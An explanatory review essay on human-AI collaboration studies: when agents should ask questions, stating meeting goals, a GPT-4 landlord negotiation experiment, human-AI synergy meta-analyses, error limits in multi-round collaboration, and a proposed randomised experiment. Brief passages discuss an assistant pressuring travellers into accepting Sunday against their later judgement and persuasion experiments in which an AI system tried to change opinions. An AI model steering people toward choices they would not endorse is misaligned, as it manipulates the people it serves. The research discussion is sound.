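Comparing only the bottom row would make asking look harmful. Sorting tasks by difficulty would help, but logs don't record everything that makes a task hard or a user skilled. Anthropic's staff became more successful on their hardest tasks between August and December 2025 while intervening less, but the agent, the users and the tasks could all have changed in those months. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but a larger sample does not remove this bias. To measure the effect of asking, a developer could let the agent decide when to ask, then randomly block some of its questions and compare the results.

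Kim and colleagues had their ten participants plan one trip with a language model and another with a person. Indirect influence made up 25% of the influential remarks with the model and 15% between people. They suggest that people more often acknowledge a suggestion and settle it within a few turns. If so, human partners come closer to open negotiation, but ten participants are too few to establish this, and the researchers did not test whether more open negotiation led to better trips.

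### Stating the goal before a meeting

An AI system might need to ask fewer questions if people stated their goals beforehand. Tankelevitch and Rintel, of Microsoft Research, use meetings as their test case and argue that stating a meeting's goal early brings disproportionate benefits later, for the people and for AI agents that help them. For example, if an invitation is headed "Budget", an AI note-taker has to guess what matters. If the invitation says "Decide which of two suppliers to drop", the note-taker can collect the arguments for each, and anyone can check afterwards whether the group decided.

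Their workshop paper also reviews research on explicit goals and proposes six requirements for designing new tools. It makes a reasonable case for building them. But even if meetings with clear goals went better, the goals might not be the cause, because organisers who write down a goal may also choose the right participants and prepare more carefully. A fair test would be to ask a randomly chosen group of organisers to state a goal, then compare what their meetings achieved with what other organisers' meetings achieved.

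Writing a goal down can also change it. Two colleagues trying to agree on the sentence about suppliers may discover that one of them wanted to renegotiate both contracts. A tool that only records goals would miss this disagreement or make one colleague's version permanent. Molinaro and colleagues, who build on this work, propose a shared record that organises each goal around seven questions and changes with the goal. Such a record would give researchers the before-and-after comparison that the CollabLLM study lacks.

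### Negotiating with an AI landlord

*From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) reports a study of negotiation between two sides with opposed interests. Thirty-two people played tenants, and GPT-4 played a landlord instructed to maximise its own payoff. They negotiated over one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent includes. Each side could see only its own payoffs. The tenant got 110 points and the landlord 20 if the rent covered all utilities, compared with 5 and 95 if it covered none.

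The two sides could still gain by cooperating, because one side's loss did not always equal the other's gain. If the tenant gave up the last improvement in utilities, they lost 10 points and the landlord gained 15. With several issues to trade, a tenant could accept that loss in return for a larger gain on another.

Without help, tenants did about as well with three issues as with one, but significantly worse with five and worse again with seven. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai then gave them a display that estimated which options the landlord would accept. It starts by treating all seven options on an issue as equally likely. If the landlord proposes option 4, the display gives that option a weight of 0.8, its two neighbours 0.4 each and the other four 0.1 each. Dividing by the total weight of 2 gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. The display also adjusts for how consistent the landlord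 has been and which options the landlord has avoided. It then highlights options that are good for the tenant and likely to be accepted.

With this help, the tenants' payoffs no longer fell significantly as the number of issues rose. The combined payoff of tenant and landlord also improved, so the tenants' gains did not come only at the landlord's expense. Participants reported less mental effort. The effect on time is unclear, because the paper describes conversations with the display as shorter in one passage and longer in another.

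Everyone negotiated without the display first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people who had already used the display could not forget what it had taught them. A second group that negotiated twice without the display would have solved both problems. The evidence for the decline without help is stronger because the researchers varied the order in which people faced different numbers of issues.

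The limit on how many issues people can handle probably carries over to goal negotiation. An assistant that raises dates, price, distance, breakfast and cancellation terms together may get worse answers than one that raises them in smaller groups. The study doesn't show that the limit is three, because it didn't test four, and real issues vary in importance. The need to guess the other side's payoffs should not carry over, because a travel assistant that works only for the traveller has no reason to hide what it wants, and one that earns commission should disclose it. The landlord study also can't show whether conversation improves a goal, because a fixed payoff table set what each tenant was supposed to want.

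*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), like Dignum and Dignum, distinguishes negotiation over conflicting interests from other kinds of disagreement, such as deliberation over competing proposals. The tenants were negotiating, but a traveller and an honest assistant would mostly be deliberating.

### When people and AI systems do better together

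Even a good conversation may be unnecessary if the person or the AI system would have done better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A combination shows *augmentation* if it does better than the person alone, and *synergy* if it does better than either the person or the AI system alone.

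*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating analysis from the same group, extends the comparison. The earlier experiments mostly involved traditional AI, not systems that generate text or images.

| Analysis | Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Augmentation, all tasks | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| | Synergy, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| | Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
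| | Synergy, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| | Synergy where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| | Synergy where the AI system was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| *AutoAnalysis* | Augmentation | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| | Synergy | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

People usually did better with an AI system than alone, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination did significantly better on creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, than on decision tasks, where they chose from a fixed set of options. The gain of 0.19 on creation tasks could still be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 results. The update has 1,955 results for the comparison with people alone (augmentation) but only 171 for the comparison with the better of the two (synergy), and results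 varied widely in both analyses.

In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. People were less accurate than the system at detecting fake hotel reviews, at 55% against 73%, and the two together reached 69%, which was worse than the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the system. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so they could overrule a system that was more accurate than they were.

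An AI system can be better than a traveller at spotting a fake review without being better at deciding what the traveller wants from the trip, so this result doesn't count against giving people the final say over goals. Researchers can measure synergy only on tasks that the AI system can also do alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tasks that require both partners. Their findings are a reason to let the system settle more of the facts while the person settles the goal. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI system in advance. Those showed a gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

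People may also need practice working with an AI system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and finds tentative evidence of higher synergy when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI system were associated with positive synergy when participants received this feedback and negative synergy when they didn't. Someone choosing a career or a research question may wait years for such feedback, so practice will probably help less with those goals.

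### Criteria for a conversation of several rounds

An average can hide both how often an AI system talks people out of good answers and how often it fails to supply good answers they had missed. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) set a separate limit on each failure. In their method, the person and the AI system each propose a set of possible answers in every round.

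- *Counterfactual harm* occurs when the person's set contains the right answer but the AI system's set leaves it out.
- A *complementarity error* occurs when the person's set lacks the right answer and the AI system fails to supply it.

The user chooses when each rule applies. For instance, the rule against harm could cover any answer the person has proposed at least once, or only an answer they have repeated for two rounds. The user also sets the acceptable rate of each error.

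The system controls how many answers it includes with two thresholds, one for answers the person has proposed and one for the rest. A higher threshold admits less probable answers. After each problem, it adjusts the threshold for harm as follows:

τ_new = max(0, τ + η(E − ε))

E is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not, ε is the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each harmful omission raises the threshold by 0.095, and each problem without one lowers it by 0.005. The increases and decreases balance when harm occurs in 5% of problems, which is the acceptable rate. Noorani and colleagues prove that after T problems the average rate is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT), or 6.1% after 1,000 problems in this example. The other threshold works the same way. The proof makes no assumptions about how people behave, but it doesn't ensure that the answers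 are useful, because a system that listed every possible answer would never make either error.

Fifty people recruited through the website Prolific tested the method by counting shapes in pictures, over 1,000 interactions. They saw a picture for one second and guessed a range of three numbers. The AI system, which had a blurred or otherwise noisy copy of the picture, then suggested its own set of numbers, and people could look again for half a second and revise their guess. In one version of the test, people abandoned a correct range 5.1% of the time when the system's set contained the right number and 35.3% when it did not. Some of this gap may arise because the same pictures were difficult for both the person and the system. Comparing versions avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People lost more correct answers when the system had a looser limit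 on harm, and recovered more when it had a stricter limit on complementarity errors.

This study tests decisions rather than goals, because the right number of shapes cannot change. The criteria would still be useful for goals if the person's later judgement replaced the known answer. In the Sunday example, an assistant that follows the request literally never harms the half of travellers who should keep their dates, but it fails the half who would have welcomed the change. An honest proposal avoids both errors. Under pressure, three in ten of all travellers accept Sunday although they would not endorse it, so 60% of those who should have kept their dates are harmed. The method could adjust for this only after travellers had given their later judgement.

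### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would randomly assign people to instruction following, preference elicitation or goal negotiation, and give each group the same tasks. Some tasks should have a settled goal, such as booking a specified train, and others an open one, such as planning a conference trip or a research proposal. If negotiation helps by improving goals, its advantage should appear mainly in tasks with open goals.

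All three assistants should use the same model and have access to the same information. The first would act on each request without asking questions. The second could ask questions, including "Could you come on Sunday if the near hotel were cheap?", but could not recommend a change. The third could ask questions and recommend changes. Without this control, the negotiating assistant might do better only because it had checked Sunday prices.

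Everyone would have the same total time, perhaps 30 minutes, including reading time. People with the first assistant could use this time to inspect results and rewrite their requests, so that the other groups would not benefit merely from thinking for longer. A fourth group could plan alone to show how much goals change without an AI system.

Participants would write down their goal before they began and again at the end. Independent judges would score each result against both versions without knowing which assistant produced it. The judges should not see the conversations, which can distract from the work itself. When Kim and colleagues showed two teaching assistants the same student's conversation log, one gave the assignment a 0 and the other left its mark at 100.

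A month later, the researchers would tell participants about any relevant facts or alternatives the assistant had left out, so that a successful manipulation would not be mistaken for endorsement. They would then show participants both goals in random order and ask which one they would want an assistant to serve. Mirsky and colleagues warn that success on a task can hide dependence on the system or a failure to learn, so the follow-up should also include a similar task that participants do without an assistant.

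Such an experiment would need about 390 people per approach, or nearly 1,200 for the three main groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. That difference is about the size of the average gain in creation tasks.

None of these studies makes the full comparison, though several contain parts of it.

| Study | Could the goal change? | Who or what judged the result | Later check |
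|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Perhaps, but the method assumed a fixed preference | The participants | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, but nobody measured it | The participants | None |
| Parmar and Silpasuwanchai | No | A payoff table | None |
| Noorani and colleagues | No | The correct count | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments | Opinions could, and the AI system was trying to change them | The participants' own ratings | After five to ten months |

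GATE's experiments gave each method five minutes. In AssistanceZero's study, people tried several kinds of help, but the researchers had chosen the house they were building. The participants who reflected on respect could revise their views, but none of them used a version without reflection.

Among studies with real people, the CollabLLM study comes closest to comparing the three approaches. Participants worked on their own documents, and the study's three assistants roughly resemble the three approaches, although CollabLLM's training mixes questions with suggestions. Researchers could repeat the study with a current model, separate the questions from the suggestions, record each participant's goal at the start and end of the session, and contact participants again a month later.
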